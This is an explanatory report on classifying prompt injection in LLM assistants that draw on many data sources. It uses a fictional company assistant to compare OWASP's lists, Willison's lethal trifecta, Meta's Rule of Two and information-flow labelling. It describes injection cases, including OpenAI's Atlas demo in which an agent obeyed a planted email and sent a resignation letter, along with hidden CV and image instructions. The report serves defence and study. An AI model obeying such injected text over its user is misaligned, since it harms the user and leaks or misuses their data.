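# Prompt injection in LLM applications: how the threat is classified and how well the classifications cover assistants with many data sources

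## What prompt injection is and why an assistant with many sources is exposed to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most workplace assistants. The attacker places text where the model will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a comment on a support ticket, and the model treats that text as an instruction, against the wishes of the developer or user. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection first on its latest list for LLM applications, as Coker reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

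A multi-source assistant is an LLM application that answers or acts using several data stores, which differ in who writes to them and how confidential they are. These can include a company's mail, shared documents, chat, tickets and databases, and often the open web. People outside the company can usually write to at least one of these stores, for example by sending an email, and that might be enough for an attack.

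### One context, three kinds of text

The context is all the text a model reads before it produces its next output. The user's question is often a small part of it. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers build injections, write the context as C = (s, u, d):

- s is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions ("you are a support assistant for this company, answer politely, don't discuss prices").
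- u is the user's message.
- d is a set of data segments: documents, web pages, the output of tools, replies from other AI agents, notes the system saved from earlier sessions.

The developer wants the model to follow s and u, and to treat d purely as material to work on.

The model receives the parts separated by commas in that notation as one long sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), from which it repeatedly computes a likely next token. Applications mark where one part ends and another begins, and vendors train their models to give the developer's text more weight than a retrieved document. Both measures make a model less likely to act on a sentence in d, but neither makes it impossible, whereas an operating system can block one program from writing into another's memory.

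Developers also cannot solve this by having the model ignore d, because an assistant that summarises a contract is only useful if the contract affects what it writes. Damianakis and Psounis attribute both the power of these systems and their vulnerability to a design choice that lets any token in the context, in principle, influence what the model does next.

They also define the attack formally. The attacker chooses a text x of k tokens from the model's vocabulary V and inserts it into u or into one of the segments of d. The model then produces a response R. Let O be the attacker's objective, and let JUDGE(R, O) be true when R achieves O in violation of the developer's policy. The attacker looks for the x in V^k that maximizes the probability that JUDGE(R, O) is true.

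An attack succeeds only with some probability, because models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and work the next time. A tester can try only a sample of the possible injected texts x, while an attacker looks for the one most likely to work. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens. That is too many to test individually, which is a large part of why people try to sort attacks into types.

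### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Direct injection comes through the user's own message. For example, a developer builds a translation tool and instructs the model to translate whatever the user types. A user then overrides that instruction, harmlessly in this case, by typing a request for a short computer program, worded so that the model writes the program instead of translating the request.

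Indirect injection comes through content the assistant reads. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page whose author added a line telling the model to answer with a single word of approval. A user asks for a summary of the page and gets only that word. The page's author never had access to the assistant, and the user did nothing wrong.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often confuse the two. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get content that the model's maker trained it to refuse. In the "grandma" trick, for example, a user asks the model to play a kindly grandmother, hoping that the role will make it less likely to refuse. If the user sends this to a bare model with no system prompt, there is no developer's instruction to override, so Damianakis and Psounis count it as a jailbreak and not as an injection.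 The translation tool is the reverse case, an injection without a jailbreak, because the tool broke the application's rules but the program it wrote was harmless.

A jailbreak is defined by its goal, and prompt injection by its mechanism. The two can overlap (a document could contain an injected request for forbidden content), but success in defending against one doesn't carry over to the other. A model that reliably refuses to produce dangerous material may still follow an injected instruction to forward a spreadsheet to the wrong address, because forwarding spreadsheets is a routine user request.

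The line between direct and indirect injection is somewhat blurred. Suppose a user copies a suspicious email into the chat window and asks what it means. The formal definitions here go by the route the text took, so the email counts as direct because it arrives in u, even though a third party wrote it and the user is the victim. Damianakis and Psounis partly address this by putting text quoted inside a user's message in the lowest tier of authority, along with web pages and retrieved documents. Anyone assessing a real assistant shouldn't assume that a direct injection comes from a hostile user.

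One cannot always recognise an injection from its wording. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing a sentence that asks the reader to send the completed report to an address given below it. That sentence is part of the text to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. A filter that looks only at the document therefore cannot get both cases right.

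### How one question travels through a workplace assistant

A connector lets an assistant read from or write to one outside system, such as a mailbox or a ticket system. Retrieval searches the connected sources and copies the passages it finds into the context. Together, connectors and retrieval fill d.

Suppose Priya, who manages the account of a customer called Northgate, asks her company's assistant an ordinary question: "What did we tell Northgate about the delivery date, and does it still hold?"

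1. The application puts the developer's standing instructions into the context (s), followed by Priya's question (u).
2. It turns the question into searches and sends them through the connectors to her mailbox, the ticket system, the shared drive and the team chat. Suppose that each connector uses Priya's own permissions, so the searches can return anything she could open herself.
3. Retrieval ranks the results by how well they match the question and copies the best few into the context (d). This time it picks an email from Northgate's buyer, a colleague's reply, a ticket about a late part, two paragraphs of the contract and a chat message from the warehouse.
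4. The model reads all of this and produces an answer: the company promised the 14th, a part is late, and the 21st now looks more likely.
5. The assistant offers to write to Northgate with the new date. If Priya agrees, the mail connector sends the message from her account.

Some systems search once, before the model runs. In others, the model calls the search tools, reads the results and searches again, so a passage from the first search can affect the next query.

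Priya wrote one sentence of that context. She didn't choose the passages and probably never saw them. The buyer at Northgate and whoever opened the ticket wrote some of them. If the buyer's email had contained a line addressed to AI assistants, the ranking step would not have filtered it out, because it ranks by relevance and the email was highly relevant. The line would have been in the same context as the contract and the internal chat.

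An assistant that only summarises one document and shows the summary to the user gives an attacker little to steal. An attacker who wrote the document can distort the summary, which may be bad enough, but already knows what the document contains. If the assistant also reads a second source, the attacker's text can appear in the context alongside text the attacker has no right to see. If a connector lets the assistant send mail, the attacker may be able to get that text out. Each new connector also adds people who can write into the context, and only one of them needs to be hostile for an attack.

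OpenAI and the security agencies describe the exposure similarly. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* contrasts early systems, which were conversations between one user and one AI, with today's conversations, which may include content from many sources. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives web search as an example of a source that can add text to the context and so enable indirect injection. The agencies say that every component of an agentic AI system widens the attack surface.

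OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) includes a demonstration with Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click, type and send mail for the user. The user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, a request about as routine as Priya's. While working on it, the agent came across an email that OpenAI's testing system had planted in the inbox. It followed the instruction in that email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation, and never wrote the out-of-office reply.

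### The first papers

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in a blog post on 12 September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Before then, people had been showing publicly that they could get applications built on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, to ignore their instructions.

In November 2022 Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published one of the first research papers on prompt injection, also about GPT-3. They distinguished goal hijacking, in which the attacker gets the model to do a different task, from prompt leaking, in which the attacker gets it to reveal the developer's instructions. In both, the attacker types into the application.

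In early 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once applications fetch web pages and emails, an attacker can leave text where an application will later pick it up, without typing anything into the application. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on applications of the time, including Microsoft's Bing chat. Of the two papers, theirs is more important for multi-source assistants, since most of what such an assistant does is read other people's text.

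### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Programs use the language SQL to give commands to databases. In an SQL injection, a website pastes whatever a visitor typed into a form straight into a database command, so a visitor can change the command by typing carefully chosen text. Prompt injection is similar in that a developer joins trusted instructions and untrusted content into one string, and the content ends up working as an instruction.

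In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article argues that the resemblance between the two attacks is dangerous. Its example is a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model complies. So far this looks like SQL injection, with a CV in place of a web form.

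Developers can fix SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, and the database engine never interprets that text as a command, whatever it contains. This works because a database handles commands and values as different kinds of thing. An LLM has no such separation. In an LLM, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer instructions over data, or marking which part is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

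He instead compares prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with high privileges into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable", so the sensible aim is to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. Developers should assume that an attacker may gain the use of every tool the model can call, and should limit those tools in ways that don't depend on the model's behaviour. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong choice for the task.

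The argument's account of the mechanism seems solid, but its forecast is weaker. David C's wording varies from "very possible" that the attack may never be totally mitigated to a plain statement that the risk can't be. The forecast is also about the model, and engineers can enforce some boundaries outside it. Damianakis and Psounis mention designs that control what an agent may do and where its data may flow, however the model behaves. They note that even the strongest of these designs leave the confusion inside the model unchanged. An assistant that can't send the contract to anyone might still give Priya the wrong delivery date.

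David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is simple and works well for a program that reads mail from strangers, but it is meant to prevent the mixing of sources that makes a multi-source assistant useful. In Priya's case, the context includes text from Northgate's buyer, so the assistant should drop to the buyer's privileges. The buyer isn't allowed to read the internal chat or the ticket, so the rule, taken literally, forbids the answer Priya wanted.

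David C insists on all this because he fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. That attack was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, by which time many database-backed websites had been built without protection against it. He worries that developers will now put LLMs into most applications while expecting a fix like the one for SQL injection. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the agency had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might prove to be the "SQL injection of the future".

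### What OpenAI and the agencies expect

OpenAI published the Atlas post with the resignation letter on 22 December 2025, two weeks after the NCSC's post. In it, the company explained a security update and compared prompt injection to online fraud, because it expects that neither will ever be completely eliminated. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train an LLM to attack the company's browser agent. This automated attacker found a new class of working injections, some of which led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist them and strengthened the safeguards around it.

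The admission deserves some weight, since OpenAI sells the product and had no commercial reason to overstate the problem. The company expects a quick cycle of finding and patching attacks to keep lowering the risk, and reports "early promise", but this optimism deserves less weight because the post includes no success rates from before or after the update.

OpenAI and the NCSC make nearly the same forecast for different reasons. The NCSC's David C attributes the problem to how LLMs work. OpenAI attributes it mostly to attackers adapting, as swindlers do, though it also concedes that the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. Faster patching is a reasonable main strategy against adaptive attackers, but if the architecture is the problem, patching helps only at the margin and the important decisions are about what the assistant can access. OpenAI moved a little towards the second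 view in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so detecting malicious strings is only part of the problem.

Official statements since then have been no more hopeful. In May 2026 the six agencies behind the Australian-led guidance advised organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many workplace assistants would conflict with this advice because people buy them to search their whole mailbox. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again listed prompt injection among the risks of combining autonomy, access to tools and operational privileges. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports a blunter position from the same agency and a call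 for controls in the harness, meaning the software around the model.

Industry bodies use softer language. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes defending against prompt injection as ongoing work for model developers. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a London security conference in June.

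### What a taxonomy is for

If nobody expects a complete fix for prompt injection, it is more useful to ask which injections a given safeguard stops than whether an assistant is safe from them all. Answering that question requires an agreed way to tell injections apart. A taxonomy provides one by sorting attacks into named types.

Every taxonomy sorts attacks by some property, called its axis. The email in the Atlas demonstration can be classified in several ways. It is an indirect injection in an email when sorted by delivery (how the text reached the model), and an unauthorised action, sending a letter, when sorted by goal. Sorting by construction groups it with other texts that get the model to comply in the same way, whatever they ask for. All of these labels can be right at once, and none of them determines the others. Someone choosing a mail filter needs the delivery label, while someone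 deciding which actions should require the user's confirmation needs the goal label.

Chang and colleagues want a taxonomy to help people find the causes of attacks on real systems, see which kinds of attack a test set contains, and state which kinds a defence addresses. They use a property as an axis only if no other axis captures it and changing it changes what a defence must do or assume. An email assistant that reads messages from strangers and keeps a long-term memory faces very different injections from a tool that summarises one document and forgets it. A defence with an excellent score may have been tested only on the kinds of attack that the summarising tool faces.

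Damianakis and Psounis count more than a dozen research taxonomies of prompt injection with incompatible main axes, and more than twenty public datasets of attacks, none of which uses a standard set of categories. They find that the schemes from the main standards and industry bodies share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. That split is very coarse for an assistant with many sources. It puts the buyer's email, the supplier's ticket, the warehouse's chat message and a page from the open web in the same "indirect" category, although quite different people can write to each of them.

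## Describing the assistant: who can write to each source and what the assistant can reach

To check a taxonomy against an assistant, we need to know what the assistant reads, who could have written it and what the assistant can do next. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, recommends an inventory of every AI agent in use, listing its owner, its purpose, the systems and data it can reach and the actions it can take. It also recommends identifying which low-trust inputs can influence the agent. A multi-source assistant's exposure to such inputs differs by source, so the inventory needs a row for each source.

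### The inventory

From here on, the example is Priya's assistant, which is fictional. To answer her question about Northgate, it used four of its sources: outside mail, internal chat, shared documents and customer tickets. It can also query the company's finance database, search the web and send mail from the user's account. Its memory is a set of short notes that it saves in one session and reads in later ones.

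| Source | Who can write to it | Source label | Confidentiality | What the assistant saves from it | Where the connector can send data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside mail | Anyone with an employee's address | Untrusted | Mixed | Notes on contacts and promises | Any email address |
| Internal chat | Employees | Trusted | Confidential | Nothing | Nowhere (read only) |
| Shared documents | Employees | Trusted | Open to all staff | Nothing | Nowhere (read only) |
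| Customer tickets | Customers and support staff | Untrusted | Mixed | Notes on open problems | Nowhere (read only) |
| Finance database | Finance staff | Trusted | Confidential | Nothing | Nowhere (read only) |
| Web search | Anyone with a website | Untrusted | Public | Nothing | The search provider and any site the assistant opens |
| Memory | The assistant | Trusted | Depends on the notes | (Holds the notes) | The user's later sessions |

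The source label records a decision by the company, which here trusts whatever its employees write, including anything an employee with a grudge writes in the chat. Chang and colleagues point out that a trusted label neither guarantees that the content is harmless nor authorises every instruction in it.

Some of the rows oversimplify who can write to a source. The company trusts the database because only finance staff enter records in it. But if each payment record includes a reference line that the customer typed when paying, an outsider can put a sentence into one of the company's most confidential sources without having any access to it. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a security architecture for agents, avoids this mistake by treating every source as untrusted by default and assuming that an attacker controls the free-text parts of any tool's output. The drawback is that a label shared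 by every source doesn't help the company decide where to be most careful. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) instead allows each field to have its own label, so the company could trust a payment's amount and date but not its reference line.

Shared documents have a similar problem. Only employees can save files to the drive, but they save files that other people wrote, such as a supplier's PDF. If the label depends on where a file is stored, the PDF becomes trusted once someone moves it from the mailbox to the drive.

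### Counting the pairs

If the table is right, outsiders can write to three sources (mail, tickets and the web), and two others are confidential (chat and the finance database). That makes six pairs in which the assistant can read untrusted text from one source and private data from the other. A list of the six individual sources doesn't show these pairs, because each pair combines two rows of the table.

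Someone who approves connectors one at a time can easily miss this. Adding a shared calendar that accepts invitations from anyone creates two new pairs, one with each confidential source. OpenAI's guide recommends reviewing each capability both alone and in combination, and says that access to sensitive data plus the ability to send things outside creates a path for disclosure. It also warns that a read-only connector may gain a write action in an update, so the inventory needs regular checking.

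The count of six is low because the mailbox and the ticket system both hold private messages from other customers alongside whatever an attacker sends. If the company counts those two as private as well, there are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, two of which match a source with itself.

A pair becomes an attack only if retrieval brings both passages into the same context and the model acts on the hostile one. The first condition is easy to meet. Priya's question about Northgate brought together an outside email, a ticket and an internal chat message, so one routine request produced two of the six pairs.

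*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) advises treating any deployment that mixes untrusted content with instructions and private data as high risk, unless it has strong controls on provenance, isolation and authorisation. That would make nearly every multi-source assistant high risk by default. This seems right, but it doesn't help a company choose between two such assistants.

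### Authority levels

Model developers already rank the channels through which text reaches a model, by how much authority each one has. Damianakis and Psounis condense several vendors' documents into six tiers:

- **Absolute:** the model maker's hard rules and safety training.
- **Full:** the system prompt of the platform that provides the model.
- **High:** the developer's prompt, and most of the definitions that tell the model how to call its tools.
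- **Medium:** the user's messages and settings.
- **Low or none:** the model's own earlier replies and working notes.
- **None:** tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, messages from other agents, text quoted inside a user's message, and memory that the system extracted automatically.

By default, text from a lower tier must not override an instruction from a higher one, however authoritative it sounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's document on how its models should behave, gives two examples. The model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse is a default that ranks below the user's request. It should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because a hard rule forbids it. The first version of the Model Spec, as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, also requires the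 model to treat any instructions inside attachments and tool outputs as information.

Damianakis and Psounis caution that the tiers are not a standard, and that vendors disagree about where the model's own replies belong. A bigger problem for an inventory is that all six of the assistant's sources fall in the bottom tier, including the memory, which Priya's company trusts. The finance database therefore has the same authority as a stranger's web page. This is fine as guidance for the model, which shouldn't follow instructions from either, but the tiers don't show who can write to each source or who may read it.

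### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, leaves authority aside and asks what an agent can combine. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally.

His post lists 17 cases of such theft since April 2023 in production systems from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. Researchers found most of the cases.

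Priya's assistant has all three properties, and the mail connector alone would supply them. An attacker can write to the mailbox, the mailbox contains private messages, and the assistant can send replies.

Willison's third property covers any web request, including one that loads an image, and any link that the user might click. Priya's company therefore can't stop all data from leaving just by switching off outgoing mail. A search query also sends text outside the company, and a link in an answer might do the same if Priya clicks it.

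Willison doesn't expect anyone to detect every injection, so he recommends removing one of the three properties. In *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta* he says that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove, and vendors fixed most of the 17 cases that way. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. He also points out that vendors can't protect users who combine tools from different vendors, because the dangerous combination may not exist in any one vendor's product.

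The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledged a few months later in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). It doesn't cover harms like the resignation letter in OpenAI's Atlas demonstration, where sending the letter did the damage whether or not it disclosed anything private. The trifecta also gives only one yes-or-no answer for the whole assistant, and for most workplace assistants the answer will be yes. Priya's company would learn that it has a problem, but not which of the six pairs a given question creates.

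### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and extends it beyond theft. It takes its form from a rule for programmers who work on Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells them to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In Meta's version, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

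- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (for example, by altering a record) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in one session, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

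Priya's assistant has all three, so the company would have to restrict one. Restricting A would mean reading mail only from trusted senders and ignoring tickets and the web, so the assistant couldn't say what Northgate asked for. Without B, it would have no private data to search, which would defeat its purpose. That leaves C. The assistant already does part of what Meta wants, because it asks Priya before it writes to Northgate, but it doesn't ask before it searches the web. Meta's example of a travel assistant handles this by allowing web requests only to addresses from trusted sources, not to ones the agent made up.

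Meta also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. It could start by browsing the open web with no access to private data, then permanently switch off external communication and begin reading internal systems. This would work for some of Priya's questions, but not those where she needs to look something up internally before she knows what to search for on the web.

Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can write only to unimportant systems, such as an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

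Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule less flexible than it first appears. In a workplace, almost any system worth writing to is sensitive, so an assistant with C usually has B too. The company then mostly has to choose between letting the assistant read outsiders' text and letting it act without approval.

Approval has its own weaknesses. Meta mentions users who confirm a warning without reading it, and says the rule doesn't protect against less serious outcomes such as misinformation in an answer. If an injected line had changed the delivery date in the draft to Northgate, Priya might well have approved the draft, because a wrong date is hard to spot.

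Memory is harder to classify because Meta counts the properties per session and treats a fresh context as a new session. Suppose the assistant saves a note from a hostile ticket on Monday, and the note enters the context on Tuesday when Priya asks about the finance database. Tuesday's session seems to involve no untrustworthy input, yet the model is reading an attacker's text. Meta's wording leaves open whether saving the note counts as changing state. If it does, the assistant would need approval for every note it takes from a ticket in a session with private data.

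### Combining labels

Costa and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, work at a finer scale than a whole assistant or session. They label each piece of data and then calculate the label of any mixture. In the simplest version, a piece of data has two labels:

- **Integrity** is T (trusted) or U (untrusted).
- **Confidentiality** is L (public) or H (secret).

A mixture takes the lowest integrity and the highest confidentiality among its parts, so it is untrusted if any part is untrusted and secret if any part is secret. The rule is cautious because any passage in the context might influence any part of the output. The least trustworthy writer could therefore have shaped the output, and the output could reveal the most secret passage.

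Costa and colleagues give the example of a corporate database, whose results are trusted and secret, and a web search, whose results are untrusted and public. Writing ⊔ for the operation that combines labels, a context containing both has the label

(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).

Neither source had the label (U, H) by itself. Each of the six pairs in the inventory is a way to produce it.

The labels can also be sets of people, with the confidentiality label listing who may read a piece of data and the integrity label listing who could have written it. When two pieces are combined, the new confidentiality label is the intersection of their reader sets, because only people who may read both may read the result. The new integrity label is the union of their writer sets, because anyone who could have written either piece may have contributed to the result.

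Take two of the passages that the assistant found for Priya. Suppose that the buyer at Northgate wrote the email, and that only the buyer and Priya may read it. Anyone in the warehouse channel, which includes Priya, may read and write the chat messages. For a context with both passages:

- readers = {buyer, Priya} ∩ {Priya, warehouse staff} = {Priya}
- writers = {buyer} ∪ {Priya, warehouse staff} = {buyer, Priya, warehouse staff}

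Including the ticket and the contract in the context can't give more people permission to read all of it, or rule out anyone who could already have influenced it. Priya is therefore the only person allowed to read everything in the context, and an outsider may have influenced it.

The assistant now proposes an email telling the buyer about the new date. Costa and colleagues describe two checks that a system can make before such an action, and this email fails both. The first allows a consequential action only if no untrusted content influenced it, but the buyer is among the writers. The second allows information to go out only if every recipient may read it, and the buyer isn't among the readers.

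Priya still gets her answer, because Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential and check only the assistant's actions. Their approach is therefore more practical here than the rule David C recommends, under which the assistant would drop to the buyer's privileges and couldn't answer her at all. But the checks block the email she wants to send, even though the company should be telling Northgate the new date. The label covers the whole context, so the system can't single out this one date as fine to share. Someone has to make an exception, and in this assistant Priya would do so when she approves the draft.

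The second check doesn't prevent an injection, but it limits the damage by keeping private data from anyone who isn't entitled to it. An injected instruction could still change a record, or send a misleading message to someone who is allowed to read it. The first check stops both, but it also blocks a lot of legitimate work, since a single outside email makes the context untrusted for the rest of the conversation. Costa and colleagues' full system, a defence based on information-flow control, therefore keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context where it can. Even then, someone who can see which tools the assistant calls may be able to infer a little about the private data behind its choices.

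Labels also have to be kept when the assistant saves something to memory. Suppose it saves a note that Northgate's delivery has moved to the 21st. By the combining rule, the note should keep the label of the context it came from, which records that the buyer could have influenced it and that only Priya is allowed to read it. But the company's inventory labels everything in memory as trusted, so saving the note would erase the record of the buyer's possible influence. Chang and colleagues similarly warn that a malicious rule may come back from memory as trusted guidance. The company should therefore count memory among the sources that outsiders can write to, which raises the number of pairs from six to 4 × 2 = 8.

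## What the OWASP lists cover

A company with an inventory like this will probably compare it first with the lists from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. OWASP publishes all its guidance for free and released its first Top 10, for web applications, in 2003. None of the lists has legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), which sells security tests for AI agents. A supplier hoping to sell Priya's company an assistant can expect a questionnaire that uses OWASP's category numbers.

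OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications has had editions for 2023, 2025 and 2026, and prompt injection is first in all of them, as LLM01. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, covers systems that act with some independence.

### How the definition changed

The 2023 edition already split prompt injection into direct and indirect, but it treated "jailbreaking" as another name for the direct kind. The 2025 edition, dated November 2024, narrowed jailbreaking to attacks that make the model disregard its safety rules, and the 2026 edition classifies these attacks as a subset of direct injection. When a user prompts a bare model into producing forbidden content, OWASP therefore still counts it as prompt injection (LLM01), whereas Damianakis and Psounis call it only a jailbreak.

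The wording of the definition also changed between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 version, quoted in pidsec's *OWASP LLM01:2025*, defines the vulnerability as "user prompts" changing what the model does or produces in unintended ways. Taken literally, "user prompts" leaves out most of what a multi-source assistant reads, although the rest of the entry covered web pages and files. The 2026 definition covers any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

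Neither definition requires an attacker. In one of the 2025 scenarios, a company puts an instruction into a job advert to catch applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know this asks an LLM to improve a CV for the job and triggers the instruction. Similarly, if Northgate's buyer asks Priya to "please pass this on to your whole team" and the assistant does so without Priya asking it to, that might count as LLM01 even though the buyer meant no harm. This is reasonable for a list of vulnerabilities, since the assistant has the same flaw whether or not anyone meant harm, but it is less helpful for counting attacks.

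The category numbers also change between editions, so they are ambiguous without the year. LLM06 was Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and is Unbounded Consumption (runaway computing costs and overload) in the 2026 one. Eric (2026) reports in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that on 12 August 2026, more than a week after the new edition appeared, the project's landing page still showed the 2025 list, with a statement that there was no newer version.

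### LLM01 in the 2026 edition

According to Respan's account of the 2026 entry, direct injection comes from the user or someone with the user's access path, while indirect injection comes from an external source, in content the user neither wrote nor saw. An email that Priya read last week and the assistant retrieves today is hard to classify, because it comes from an external source but she has already seen it.

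The entry lists many places where an injection can arrive, including the user's text, retrieved content, tool output, images, audio, video, the model's intermediate reasoning, and persistent memory. The injected text needn't be visible on screen or readable by a person. Although no outsider writes the model's intermediate reasoning, it can carry an injection because a model that works in several steps rereads its earlier notes. A hostile sentence from the second step can still affect the fifth, even after the model has reworded it.

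**Images and audio.** Cross-modal attacks hide instructions in an image or a sound file. The 2025 entry already had a scenario with an instruction inside an image, so Respan slightly overstates the change when it describes these attacks as an addition of the 2026 edition, though the new edition does cover them in more detail. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls them increasingly viable and mostly undefended. For Priya's assistant, the most likely route is the ticket system, where a customer might attach a photograph of a damaged part. If the company's filter checks only the ticket's text but the model also reads the photograph, any instructions in the picture bypass the filter.

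**Memory.** The entry also covers injections that persist in the assistant's saved notes or in the document collection that retrieval searches. Respan calls this a standing compromise rather than a single successful attempt. Persistence also makes cleanup harder, because deleting the original ticket doesn't delete the note the assistant saved from it.

When an agent's model can call tools, a manipulated output becomes an action in another system, with whatever access the agent's credentials allow. OWASP added this risk to LLM01 even though it has a separate list for agents.

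OWASP illustrates its entries with short scenarios. The 2025 edition had nine for LLM01, and three resemble Priya's assistant: a user asks the model to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions, an attacker alters a document in a collection that the application searches, and an attacker manipulates an email assistant into revealing information. For the 2026 entry, Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* mentions Unicode bypasses, which use unusual characters to get past filters, and self-replicating lures, which get a model to pass on the injected text.

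The advice has moved further. The 2025 entry recommended seven measures:

1. Tell the model in the system prompt what its role and limits are.
2. Specify the format of its output and check it with ordinary code.
3. Filter inputs and outputs.
4. Give the application the least access it needs.
5. Require a person's approval for high-risk actions.
6. Separate external content and mark it as untrusted.
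7. Test the system regularly with simulated attacks.

The first and sixth measures depend on the model following an instruction or heeding a mark, which is what an injection undermines. The fourth and fifth work even if the model follows the injected instructions. In 2026 OWASP emphasised this second kind. Coker reports that the approach OWASP considers most effective is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go, with detection as one layer among several. David C of the NCSC recommends a similar approach for the same reason, that LLMs have no clean equivalent of the parameterised query.

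### Where the neighbouring entries begin

LLM01 covers how someone gains influence over the model. Other entries cover the damage or the design choices that made it possible. Five of these apply directly to an assistant with many sources.

**Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02)** covers confidential data that reaches an unauthorised channel. This can happen without an injection. Coker describes the typical case as people accidentally entering private data into a model, which then appears in someone else's conversation. If an injected email gets Priya's assistant to send the internal chat to an outsider, the injection falls under LLM01 and the resulting leak under LLM02.

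The 2026 entry defines "channel" broadly to include the final answer, tool-call arguments, logs, retrieved passages and the timing of responses. A web search for "Northgate penalty clause late delivery" could therefore disclose information before the assistant answers. Citadelo, a security-testing firm, adds that severity now depends on what a recipient can learn, whether or not the disclosed text reads like ordinary language.

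**Excessive Agency (LLM03)** covers damaging actions that result from unexpected or manipulated model output, whatever caused that output. OWASP's three root causes are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Respan's examples are an extension that only needs to read email but can also send it, a read-only integration whose account can also change and delete records, and a high-impact action that nobody has to confirm.

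LLM03 is fairly distinct from LLM01. A company could fix every LLM03 problem and still have an assistant that trusts whatever strangers tell it, though the assistant would have less power to act on it. Priya's assistant avoids the third cause by asking before it writes to Northgate. It is debatable whether it has the first, since she wants it to send mail. In either case, OWASP would put the check outside the model, in code that tests each privileged call against fixed rules when the call is made.

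**Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08)** replaces the 2025 entry on leaked system prompts. It covers anything the application puts into the context that isn't meant for the user, such as the developer's instructions, retrieved policy documents, tool definitions and workflow criteria. Attackers often extract this material by prompt injection (LLM01), and they can write more precise injections once they know the names of the assistant's tools. Invicti says OWASP treats exposure mainly as an amplifier of other risks. A password in the context counts as sensitive information in its own right.

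Priya's company could find the division between LLM08 and LLM02 hard to apply. A discount policy that the assistant retrieves to decide what it may offer Northgate is both hidden context and confidential business data. Under either heading, OWASP advises never relying on the context staying secret.

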